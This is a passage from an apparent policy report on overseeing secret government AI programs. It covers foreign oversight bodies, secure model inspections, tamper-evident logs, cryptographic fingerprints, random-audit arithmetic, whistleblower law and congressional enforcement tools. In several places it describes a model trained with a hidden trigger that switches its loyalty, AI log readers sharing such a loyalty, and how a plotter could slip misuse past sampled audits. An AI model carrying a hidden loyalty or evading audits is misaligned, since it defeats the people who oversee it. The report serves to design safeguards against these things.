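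American overseers could usefully copy how the Intelligence and Security Committee handles redactions. An agency that wants to cut a passage from a report must show how publishing it would do damage. If the committee is unconvinced and the agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case in person. Asterisks mark every cut in the published version. In March 2026 the committee announced that it had examined a proposed redaction in a government document covered by a House of Commons motion and directed that it go ahead (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026), so readers of that document know that someone outside the government has seen the missing words.

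But the prime minister reviews each report before publication and can delay it. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the committee's report on Russian influence in British elections was due in March 2019 but came out only after that December's general election. The delay seems to have been about the report's conclusions rather than secrets.

The committee also has more mundane weaknesses. It did not exist for 200 days in 2024, between Parliament's dissolution in May and the appointment of new members in December. According to its annual report, problems with its resources, governance and remit had at times prevented it from doing its statutory job. In a press notice, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) said the root of the problem was that the Cabinet Office controlled its staff and resources, even though the committee oversees parts of that department. A Cabinet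 Office minister told Parliament in April 2026 that the department had agreed to the budget increase the committee wanted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). The increase will help, but the Cabinet Office still approves the budget of a committee that oversees it.

The committee's remit is also limited to seven organizations, and intelligence work has increasingly moved to units in other departments. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the science department, outside the seven. A secret AI project in that department could fall outside the committee's oversight unless the government widened the remit.

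Before a British operation can use the most intrusive surveillance, a minister must sign a warrant and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner reviews it within three working days. The prime minister appoints commissioners for three-year terms on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister, and ordinarily cannot remove one without a vote of both houses of Parliament.

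But a judge can assess only what is in the application. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance ruled that MI5 had held people's data unlawfully for years. MI5 had known about the problem long before it properly told the commissioners, who were approving its warrants in the meantime.

The Netherlands separates approval from investigation. The TIB, a board of three members, at least two of whom must have long experience as judges, reviews a minister's permission for an intrusive operation. If it finds the permission unlawful, the operation cannot go ahead. The CTIVD, which handles investigations, has direct access to the intelligence services' systems, so its investigators don't have to rely on documents selected for them. The Dutch parliament nominates the members of both bodies from a list that senior figures in the legal system draw up, which gives the prime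 minister less influence over the choice than in Britain.

Since July 2024, a temporary law has moved some of the checking from the TIB to the CTIVD when the services investigate countries with offensive hacking programs. The government argued that advance approval was too slow against hackers who keep changing servers. In return, the CTIVD can order the services to stop an operation, though the services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, a software engineer and the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. Choosing between advance approval and later checks is even harder with AI, because a model can do a great deal while three people read a request, but stopping it afterwards may be too late.

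Both countries require advance approval for particular powers, such as interception and hacking. An agency might not need fresh approval to give an AI model new instructions for searching data the agency already holds.

### Do overseers leak?

There seems to be no reliable count of leaks by overseers, so the evidence is mostly individual cases, including some from Congress. In 1976 the House voted to keep a committee's report on the intelligence agencies secret, but the journalist Daniel Schorr obtained a copy and the *Village Voice* printed it. Investigators never found his source. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unclassified draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. In 2018 the committee's former security director, James Wolfe, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with a reporter, but prosecutors did not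 charge him with leaking classified information.

In 1995 Robert Torricelli, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll had links to two killings. This case is harder to judge because officials considered the disclosure a breach of secrecy, but it was also an overseer telling the public about serious wrongdoing.

The most damaging known leaks came from inside the executive branch and its contractors. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow for years, and Edward Snowden was a contractor. During the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, while the few legislators who had been told about the project kept quiet, apart from a letter Truman wrote to a friend. The legislators briefed on Stellar Wind also kept it secret for four years. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said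 he had tipped off the *New York Times* about the program.

This comparison makes Congress look good because roughly four million people have had clearances in recent years and only a tiny share of them work for legislators. Per person, overseers may leak as often as anyone else. But an official deciding whether to admit an overseer needs to know how much risk a few more people would add. If everyone who knows a secret is equally likely to leak it, adding ten overseers to a group of 1,000 raises the expected number of leaks by 1%, while adding them to a group of 30 raises it by a third. Officials will cite this as a reason to keep overseers out of the smallest programs, which have the fewest other witnesses.

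An overseer can reduce the risk of spreading a secret by reading the documents at the agency and keeping no copies. Foreign spies can steal files from a committee's computers without any help from its staff, but they get little from an aide who has only read the documents.

### Testing a model inside a secure facility

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect that suitable hardware could let outside auditors run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights. A simpler version needs only a guarded room and some agreed rules:

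1. The inspector and the model's owner agree in writing on what the test will measure, which results may leave the room and who may see them.
2. The owner loads the model onto computers with no outside connection. The inspector checks that it is the same model the owner uses every day.
3. The inspector brings in questions that the owner's staff have not seen.
4. The computers run the test and save a full record to a drive that stays in the room.
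5. Both sides compare the results with the agreement, and only the permitted results leave.
6. They seal the drive so that another inspector can examine it later.

The second step is the easiest to fake because an owner could load a clean copy of the model. The inspector should therefore take the model from the working system, or at least compare the copy with the model running there.

Limiting how much can leak is easy. A test that releases 200 pass-or-fail results releases at most 200 bits, while a terabyte of weights contains about eight trillion, so smuggling out the weights this way would take about 40 billion such tests. A short secret can still leak, since one sentence is enough to describe a software flaw, so both sides also have to read everything before releasing it. The owner should be able to object to a result but not suppress it alone. A judge or another cleared outsider could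 settle the dispute, and the inspector should be free to report that the dispute exists.

Developers have already let outsiders work on their premises. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI examining an incident, with access limited to events between June 26 and July 13. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Every inspection report should include such a statement. In a separate three-week exercise, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman had access to OpenAI's internal codebase and documentation and its monitors' prompts, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

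Whoever hosts an inspection has power over it. When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's interrogation program, the agency made the committee's staff read millions of pages at a CIA site, on computers the CIA had set up. In 2010 the agency removed more than 900 documents or pages it had already given them. In 2014 its inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of the network. The committee's staff, meanwhile, had taken a copy of an internal CIA review back to a Senate safe without the agency's permission. A neutral site, such as a courthouse or a national laboratory, would have been better for both sides, and an AI inspection would need its own computers there.

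### Logs that reveal tampering

A secure test examines a model on one day. To find out what people did with it over a year, an inspector needs a log that nobody has edited. The usual method builds on hashes, the short codes that Anthropic published for its unrepaired software flaws. Each new log entry gets a hash computed from the entry itself and from the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

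Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone alters entry 4,000 in a log of 10,000, that entry's hash changes, and so does every later hash. The operator sends the latest hash to several outsiders every day, perhaps a court, a committee and an inspector general. Anyone rewriting last month's log would then have to get all of them to change their copies. Only entries made since the last daily hash can still be changed without detection.

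A variant arranges the hashes in a tree. An inspector can then confirm that a single entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries by checking about 14 hashes. This suits a secret program, because the inspector can verify the entry for one suspicious session without seeing any of the others.

The technology is mature, and web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch forged website certificates. However, an operator can leave something out of the log. A counter that can only go up helps, because a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering. O'Gara and colleagues list such counters among the parts that secure AI hardware would need. The inspector can also check the log against the chips' running time, as in a search for unreported programs.

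### Publishing a fingerprint now and checking the original later

Secret instructions raise a different problem. An inspector may not be able to read them until next year, and by then someone could have replaced them with a more innocent version. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The owner takes the text of the instructions, *m*, adds a long random number, *r*, and publishes the hash of the two together:

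*C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

When the inspector arrives, the owner hands over the text *m* and the random number *r*, and the inspector recomputes the hash. If it matches the published code *C*, the inspector has the same instructions the owner had on the day of publication. Instructions can be easy to guess, so without the random number, a foreign spy who suspected that a model put the president's orders above a court's could write out likely versions, hash each one and look for a match.

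A dishonest owner could publish fingerprints of two sets of instructions and later show the inspector only the harmless one. To prevent this, the rules should require one numbered fingerprint per system per day and let the inspector demand the original behind any of them. Publishing every day, even when nothing has changed, also avoids revealing to foreign governments when the instructions did change. If the system's existence is secret, the agency can give the fingerprints to a court instead.

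The method costs almost nothing and needs no new technology. Agencies and developers could use it now for instructions, model weights, training data and lists of people with access. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model was running on the fingerprinted instructions, so the inspector still has to test the working system. An owner can also refuse to hand over the original, but the refusal would be visible.

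### Hardware checks and zero-knowledge proofs

A chip can help connect the fingerprint to the running model. Some AI chips have a protected mode in which they measure the software they load and sign a statement about it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature remotely. O'Gara and colleagues describe extensions that would report how much computing power a training run used, what data it used or how the chips were connected, without revealing the model.

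Such chips have been on sale since 2023. They mostly protect a customer's data from other people who use or run the same data center, but an inspector faces an opponent who owns the building and can open the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected modes on recent Intel and AMD processors. In a report that grew out of an August 2024 workshop, O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical tampering by governments as an unsolved problem. They also warn that careless designs could leak trade secrets or help governments spy on citizens.

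A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could prove, for example, that a particular answer came from the model whose fingerprint it published in March, and the inspector would learn nothing about the weights. These proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024 researchers could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, much smaller than a frontier model, in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving one run from each of 10,000 sessions would take a single machine about 104 days. Methods have improved since, but routinely proving everything a frontier model does still looks impractical.

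As an easier alternative, the inspector can pick a few sessions, rerun them in the secure facility on the model with the published fingerprint, and see whether the answers match. Tiny differences in arithmetic between chips can prevent an exact match, but the check works well enough to catch the use of an entirely different model.

The cryptography disclosure of December 2026 makes both kinds of proof less certain. Many chips sign their statements using elliptic curves, and some zero-knowledge systems also depend on them. If Valsorda was right that the new attack breaks common curves, someone with it might be able to forge these proofs until manufacturers replace the signatures. Hash functions do not depend on elliptic curves, which is another reason to start with logs and fingerprints.

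### Comparing the options

| Method | What the overseer can learn | Leak risk | Who can shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee with cleared staff | Potentially everything, including instructions and logs | Moderate, as dozens of people may read the material | Officials who withhold papers or clearances; the committee's own majority |
| Inspector general | Anything in the agency's systems | Low, as the work stays inside the agency | The president, by dismissal; the agency, by closing databases |
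| Intelligence and Security Committee | Classified work of seven organizations | Low to moderate | The prime minister, for publication; the Cabinet Office, through staff and money |
| Judicial commissioners or TIB | What each application says | Low, as few people read it | An agency that leaves out important facts |
| CTIVD | What the Dutch services did, from their own systems | Low | Parliament, by changing the law |
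| Test in a secure facility | Agreed results only | Low, if both sides read what leaves | Whoever controls the room or the model |
| Tamper-evident log | Whether anyone changed the record; its contents if opened | Very low until someone opens it | The operator, by not recording |
| Published fingerprint | Nothing until the inspector sees the original | Very low | The owner, by a visible refusal to show the original |
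| Hardware or zero-knowledge proof | One narrow fact | Very low in theory | Whoever runs the chips |

Overseers should not rely on just one of these mechanisms. A sensible combination for a classified model would be daily fingerprints filed with a court, a tamper-evident log, and a committee and an inspector general who can each open both the fingerprints and the log. The evidence would then survive if the president dismissed the inspector general.

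### How much a random audit finds

Even with a perfect log, no committee can read everything. Suppose a log holds 10,000 privileged sessions in a month, meaning sessions in which someone used a model without its normal safeguards or was able to change it. An inspector picks 300 at random and reads them carefully. If *K* of the sessions involved misuse, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

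1 − (1 − 300/10,000)^*K* = 1 − 0.97^*K*

The chance is about 95% with 100 bad sessions, but only about 14% with five. The table gives exact results for sampling without picking any session twice.

| Sessions inspected | 100 bad | 20 bad | 5 bad | 1 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 46% | 14% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 41% | 10% |
| 4,500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 45% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of five bad sessions, the inspector would have to read almost half the log. This assumes the inspector recognizes misuse every time. If a bad session looks innocent 30% of the time, reading 300 sessions gives the inspector about an 88% chance of catching at least one if the log contains 100 bad sessions, and about a 10% chance if it contains five.

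Random audits are good at catching repeated misuse. An official who misuses a model five times a month has an 84% chance of being caught within a year, if an inspector draws a new sample of 300 sessions each month and recognizes any misuse in it. But someone plotting to seize power may need only one session to change whom a military model obeys, and another to copy its weights. Each session has a 3% chance of being sampled, and by the time an inspector reads it, the model may already have been changed or copied.

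Rare, decisive acts therefore need mandatory review. The rules could require an outside reviewer to look at every session in which someone:

- changes whom a model obeys or what it must refuse
- copies weights out of their normal storage
- switches off a safeguard, a monitor or the log
- retrains a model already in service
- gives another person privileged access.

If 40 of the 10,000 sessions fall into these categories, the inspector can read all 40 and a random sample of 260 others for the same amount of work. The system should sort sessions by what happened in them and ignore the label the user typed, because a plotter would label the session "routine maintenance". The inspector can use the random sample to check whether the sorting works.

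The reviewer should approve acts that are hard to undo before they happen. Officials will object that a soldier in battle can't wait for a judge, and sometimes they will be right. One compromise would be to follow Britain's rule for urgent warrants, letting the act go ahead and having the reviewer see it within a fixed time. Britain's limit of three working days would be far too long for a change in whom an AI-run force obeys.

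The operator should lodge the log's latest hash with outsiders before the inspector draws the sample. Otherwise, the operator could learn which sessions the inspector had chosen and alter their records. The inspector should draw the sample by a method nobody can predict or rig, such as rolling dice.

### Problems that access does not solve

All of this arithmetic assumes the log is complete. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a review of how six agencies had protected their data from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, because agencies withheld records, the office could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access to their systems or whether the team had followed security rules. Two of the agencies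 disputed the office's authority to investigate. Dorgelo and colleagues note that the White House budget office had publicly told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all" with the Government Accountability Office. Auditors knew DOGE existed, and they would have a harder time with a secret AI program whose managers kept poor records on purpose.

An inspector with complete access to a model can also miss a secret loyalty. Suppose its makers trained it to change sides when it reads a particular string of 12 random lowercase letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, and testing a million every second would take around 3,000 years. Inspectors have a better chance of finding the string in the training data and code, because someone had to put it there. Keeping sealed copies of the data, code and weights, with published fingerprints, would preserve the evidence for better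 tests later.

Technical expertise is easier to supply but still scarce. The Dutch TIB has a technical member as well as its judges, and Britain's judicial commissioners can consult a panel of technology experts. Many American overseers have to borrow engineers from the agency or company they are checking. These engineers can explain a log but are poor judges of whether their employer has left something out of it.

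An overseer may also not want to find anything. Presidents can appoint allies as inspectors general, committee chairs can protect their party, and an auditor may hope for more work from the company it audits. Giving access to several bodies with different appointers makes oversight harder to capture, but adds some risk of leaks. It helps most if each body can open the records without asking the others, so that one captured overseer cannot block the rest.

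Overseers will increasingly use AI to read the logs, since no human staff could keep up, and this creates a new way to capture the overseers. If the model reading the logs comes from the company under investigation, it may share the hidden loyalty the inspector is looking for. Davidson's idea of having rival companies check each other's models would help here too. The inspector should also personally read every session on the mandatory list.

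## When an insider reports or access is refused

People can notice things that logs and audits miss. A technician might see a colleague change a military model's instructions late at night, or a manager might tell an engineer to leave a training run out of the records. Automation will leave fewer such witnesses, so it matters more that the remaining ones can report safely. In the United States, whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing) have lawful ways to report, which depend on their employer and on whether the information is classified. The people they are reporting can often obstruct them.

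### Intelligence officials and contractors

*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes how an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can report an "urgent concern", such as serious lawbreaking in an intelligence activity or a lie to Congress about one. The complaint goes first to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and, if so, send it to the head of the agency. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees, so Congress should hear of a credible complaint within three weeks.

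If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the whistleblower may still go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow the agency head's directions for protecting classified information. DeVine gives deadlines for the other steps but none for giving these directions.

A May 2025 complaint concerning Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, stalled at this point. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reported that it alleged that officials had restricted an intelligence report "for political purposes" and that an agency lawyer had failed to report a possible crime. Tamara Johnson, then serving as inspector general, found in June that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The whistleblower decided to go to Congress but needed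 directions from Gabbard's own office to do so.

The inspector general's office asked for the directions at least monthly. Gabbard's general counsel blamed the complaint's complex classification, and Gabbard said in December that she had not known about the problem. The Gang of Eight saw the complaint in early February 2026, more than eight months after the whistleblower filed it. They had to read it and hand it back without taking notes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

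Even then, the whistleblower could not brief the committees. The directions still had not arrived by February 24, according to a letter of that date in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Gabbard's office had also refused to show the Gang of Eight the full intelligence report, citing executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential. The letter requested details of who had asserted the privilege and when. Pasternak adds that Gabbard's new general counsel had warned the whistleblower's lawyer not to share top-secret material from the complaint with Congress.

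The procedure let Gabbard, the subject of the complaint, control when Congress could hear from the person who made it. She may have had nothing to hide. Johnson's successor called the report the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint, and Republican leaders accepted her explanation.

In 2019 officials disagreed over whether a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine was an urgent concern. An intelligence official had filed the complaint, and the inspector general found it credible within 14 days. The Justice Department advised that it did not qualify, because the president was not part of the intelligence community and his phone call was not an intelligence activity. The acting Director of National Intelligence sent the complaint to Congress more than three weeks late, after the White House had released a record of the call.

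Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what is an urgent concern. But the main definition of an urgent concern still requires a problem with an intelligence activity. If a White House aide used a classified AI model to profile political opponents, government lawyers could describe it as politics or policing and argue again that no intelligence activity was involved.

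Insiders can also report to only a few recipients. Congress let intelligence whistleblowers reach it only through the intelligence committees, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). An analyst who sees AI misused against judges therefore can't take the classified details to the committee that oversees the courts. Anyone who gives those details to a journalist loses the protection of these laws and risks prison.

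The same laws do let a whistleblower tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that a complaint exists and when it went to the inspector general. A committee that knows the date can start asking about the complaint on the 22nd day.

### Losing a clearance

An agency can punish a whistleblower by revoking their security clearance, and the person often loses their job as a result. Courts rarely interfere, largely because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, and he lost his job, which required one. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to deny him the clearance.

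Egan doesn't prevent Congress from letting judges review security clearance revocations that look like retaliation. Egan was not a whistleblower, and the Court was interpreting a statute. It said that courts are reluctant to intrude on clearance decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress has banned retaliatory revocations since 2014, but DeVine notes that the ban doesn't allow judicial review or a lawsuit. Whistleblowers can appeal inside the agency and then ask for a review by a panel led by the intelligence community's inspector general. The panel has 180 days to finish its review, and the agency head can reject its recommendation.

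Retaliatory firings and demotions are also illegal, but the law leaves enforcement to the president. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* calls protections without an independent enforcer "toothless". These protections are weakest when the complaint is about the president's own allies.

Contractors have had similar protection since January 2018, which would cover an AI company's engineers who work for an intelligence agency. But an agency annoyed with one of them could ask the company to assign someone else, and a company hoping to renew its contract might agree. A stronger law covers engineers on other Pentagon contracts and lets them sue if they have received no decision on their complaint after 210 days.

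*Egan* does not block every claim. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, because the revocation was probably retaliatory. A whistleblower should check the status of the appeal before relying on that ruling.

Revocations can also silence people who keep their clearances. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that intelligence staff are learning from a campaign of firings and revocations that only silence protects their jobs. No one can count the people it has silenced, because they have not complained.

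An FBI case illustrates how long a report can take to reach Congress. In the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), a former FBI analyst alleges that officials ordered investigations of people in Los Angeles solely for protesting against immigration raids. Fields says she objected internally and that reprisals forced her out. Her disclosure to a Senate subcommittee is dated October 5, 2026, about 20 months after the first events it describes. If her allegations are true, an AI system could have carried out the same orders without an analyst who might object.

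### Nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement can't lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but people who sign one may not know that. Federal agencies are supposed to include a statement of whistleblower rights in their agreements. *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* (Wagner, 2026) reported in August that an inspector general had found no such statement in the NSA's agreements. The omission may be an oversight in an old form, but it matters more because the administration was considering a standard agreement for the whole government, which could spread the omission or correct it.

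AI companies have used money as well as legal threats to keep insiders quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

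### Company employees without a clearance

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include a safety researcher but perhaps not an accountant who notices an unexplained computing bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards.

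Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if the danger reaches the law's high threshold for catastrophe. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated it, for example by publishing a false statement about risk. California's general labor law protects employees who report any suspected crime to the government. An employee who saw an executive ordering a break-in to election computers would therefore be well protected, but one who saw the executive quietly collecting exclusive access to the company's best models would have much less protection, because that may be legal.

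The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15 with five other senators from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also bar companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back the bill.

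The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time covering contractors too. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. If Congress passes neither before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next Congress. A draft House bill would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could remove California's protections.

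The Grassley bill is a clear improvement, but its sponsors were thinking mainly of dangerous products. An employee could report a secret loyalty in a military model as a danger to national security, but a loyalty built into a model that manages a political party's campaign would be harder to fit under the bill. The intelligence whistleblower laws also cover "abuse of authority", and Congress could add those words to the bill.

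| Who sees the misuse | Where to report it | What can go wrong | Can they sue over retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence employee | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees | The agency head delays the security directions | Generally no |
| Engineer on an intelligence contract | The same | The same, and the company may side with its customer | Generally no |
| Engineer on another Pentagon contract | Inspector general or Congress | The Pentagon revokes their clearance | Yes, after 210 days without a decision |
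| Safety researcher at a California developer | State attorney general, federal authorities or the company | The danger falls short of the law's threshold | Yes |
| Other company employee | The agency that enforces the relevant law | There may be no relevant law | Depends on the state |

An employee without a clearance may not know whether what they saw was classified. They should describe it only in general terms, even to a lawyer, until they reach an inspector general who can receive the details.

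### When officials refuse an overseer

An insider's report often prompts a committee to ask for documents. If the agency refuses, the committee has several options and usually tries the gentlest first.

#### Negotiation

Committees get most of their secret documents by bargaining. An agency might let two members read a file but not copy it, or provide a summary first. The bargaining can take a few weeks or many months, and the committee may accept limits that make the document nearly useless.

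The committee should get any refusal in writing, with the name of the official responsible and the legal basis. Warner and Himes did this well when they asked who had asserted executive privilege, when and why. The committee should also demand on the first day that the agency and the developer preserve their logs, because Anthropic normally keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days and even a quick negotiation could take longer.

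#### Money and confirmations

Congress can hold back part of an agency's budget until the agency cooperates. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. A small, embarrassing cut like this does little damage to useful work. But Congress usually has to wait for an annual spending or defense bill to make one, and the president can veto that bill.

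Officials can also find money elsewhere. When Congress cut off aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s, White House staff funded them with private donations and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. An AI project may need even less money. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies its chatbot for $1. Congress can hardly stop a project by cutting its funding when a company supplies the AI almost free, though it could forbid the agency to use it.

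Senators can refuse to confirm a nominee until they get their documents, but this works only if the president wants the nominee confirmed soon. In June 2026 Trump delayed his own choice for Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to press Congress for a voter ID law, according to WTOP News' *Trump delays his own national intelligence nominee, fueling tension with fellow Republicans* (2026). An acting official can also do a lot without the Senate's approval. Bill Pulte, who ran the office in the meantime, announced a 30% staff cut hours before the vote on Clayton, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026).

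#### Subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. A congressional committee can usually issue one within weeks if its majority agrees, but enforcing it against an official is harder. Congress can refer someone who defies a subpoena to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. When the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in 2012, his own department declined to prosecute him. Congress can also arrest people itself, but it has not done so since the 1930s.

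Subpoenas work better against AI companies than against the executive branch, because companies have no executive privilege of their own and dislike public fights with Congress. However, they may dislike a fight with the president more. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts while they worked with the White House on secret safety measures. A president can also sue to stop a company from complying. Trump sued after a House committee subpoenaed his accountants in April 2019, and he and the committee did not settle until September 2022.

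#### Lawsuits

Court orders are binding but slow. In 2007 the House demanded evidence about the dismissal of federal prosecutors, and it reached a settlement 21 months later. Its demand for testimony from Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, took about two years to resolve. The dispute that led to Holder's contempt began with a subpoena in October 2011, but a judge didn't order the department to produce documents until January 2016, and the parties settled in 2019. None of these cases depended on classified information, which would probably have made them slower.

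Judges are particularly cautious about military secrets. In 1948 an Air Force bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia and killed nine people. Three widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying its release would harm national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with the government six to three. It held that a judge should not insist on reading a document, even in private, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that it contains military secrets.

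The government declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead men found it online in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to make required safety changes, but gave no details of the secret equipment. The families went back to court and lost again in 2005. The judges did not find that the government had lied, because they thought its original claim could be read as protecting information about how the bomber worked. Even so, a judge could probably have read the report in 1953 and removed anything dangerous.

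*Reynolds* concerned a private lawsuit, and Congress has a stronger claim to secrets than a private plaintiff does. But the state secrets privilege could easily stop a fired AI engineer from proving retaliation, even in a lawsuit against a company. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a case against a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret prisons, because the government said a trial would expose state secrets.

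#### Disclosure by Congress

Congress can also publish a secret itself. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and place thousands of pages on the record. The Supreme Court later held that the protection covered what Gravel and his aide did at the meeting, but not the private publication of the papers as a book.

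The Senate has a more orderly procedure. Its intelligence committee votes to disclose classified information and tells the president, who has five days to object. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide whether to release it. The House has a similar rule, and its intelligence committee used it in 2018 to release a Republican memo criticizing FBI surveillance. The memo came out four days after the vote, with the president's approval. The FBI had warned that the memo left out important facts, and such omissions are a risk whenever the majority party chooses what to publish.

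Disclosure is the only one of these steps that can be completed within days. It also cannot be undone, and agencies will share less with a committee that has published their secrets. A committee that suspects an imminent seizure of power should be willing to disclose anyway, but it can often publish the instructions a model follows without revealing how the model works.

| Step | Main strength | Main cost | Likely delay |
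|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Gets documents without a fight | Limits on who can read them | Weeks to months |
| Withholding money | Affects officials directly | Can disrupt useful work | Months, often until the next annual bill |
| Blocking confirmations | Needs only the Senate | Leaves an acting official in charge | Weeks to months |
| Subpoena | Strong against companies | Officials may ignore it | Weeks to issue, sometimes years to enforce |
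| Lawsuit | Produces a binding order | A loss can weaken later committees | About two to seven years |
| Disclosure | Works even if the executive objects | May expose a real secret | Days to weeks |

### The Senate's investigation of CIA interrogation

The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of the CIA's program for detaining and interrogating prisoners after the September 11 attacks is a good test of these powers, because the committee had most of the advantages an overseer could want. It voted 14–1 to investigate in March 2009, soon after a new president had ended the program. The CIA agreed to open its files, and the committee's staff had clearances and years to read them.

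The committee still struggled. Documents disappeared from its computers at the CIA site. Republicans withdrew from the inquiry within months, after the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation of the same events and some witnesses became unwilling to talk. The White House also withheld about 9,400 documents without formally claiming executive privilege.

In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee that his agency had searched computers used by the committee's staff. The CIA wanted to know how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that agreed with some of their criticisms. A CIA lawyer then asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the staff. According to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, the committee's report mentioned that lawyer by name more than 1,600 times.

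When Feinstein made the search public in March, Brennan dismissed the accusation of hacking as "beyond the scope of reason". He apologized in July, after the CIA's inspector general confirmed the improper access. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody from the CIA or the committee. A review board appointed by the CIA later recommended against punishing the five CIA employees involved, partly because the agency and the committee had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network.

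The committee approved its full report of more than 6,000 pages in December 2012. It published a summary two years later, after months of arguing over redactions, but the full report is still secret. The summary concluded that the CIA's harsh methods had not been effective and that the agency had misled Congress and the White House. The CIA admitted mistakes but disputed much of this. In 2015 Congress restricted government interrogators to methods in the Army's published manual.

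The committee eventually won, but it took five years and nine months to publish anything, and the program it was investigating had already ended. A committee investigating an active AI project could face the same resistance from officials who still had the AI.

### Remedies fixed in advance

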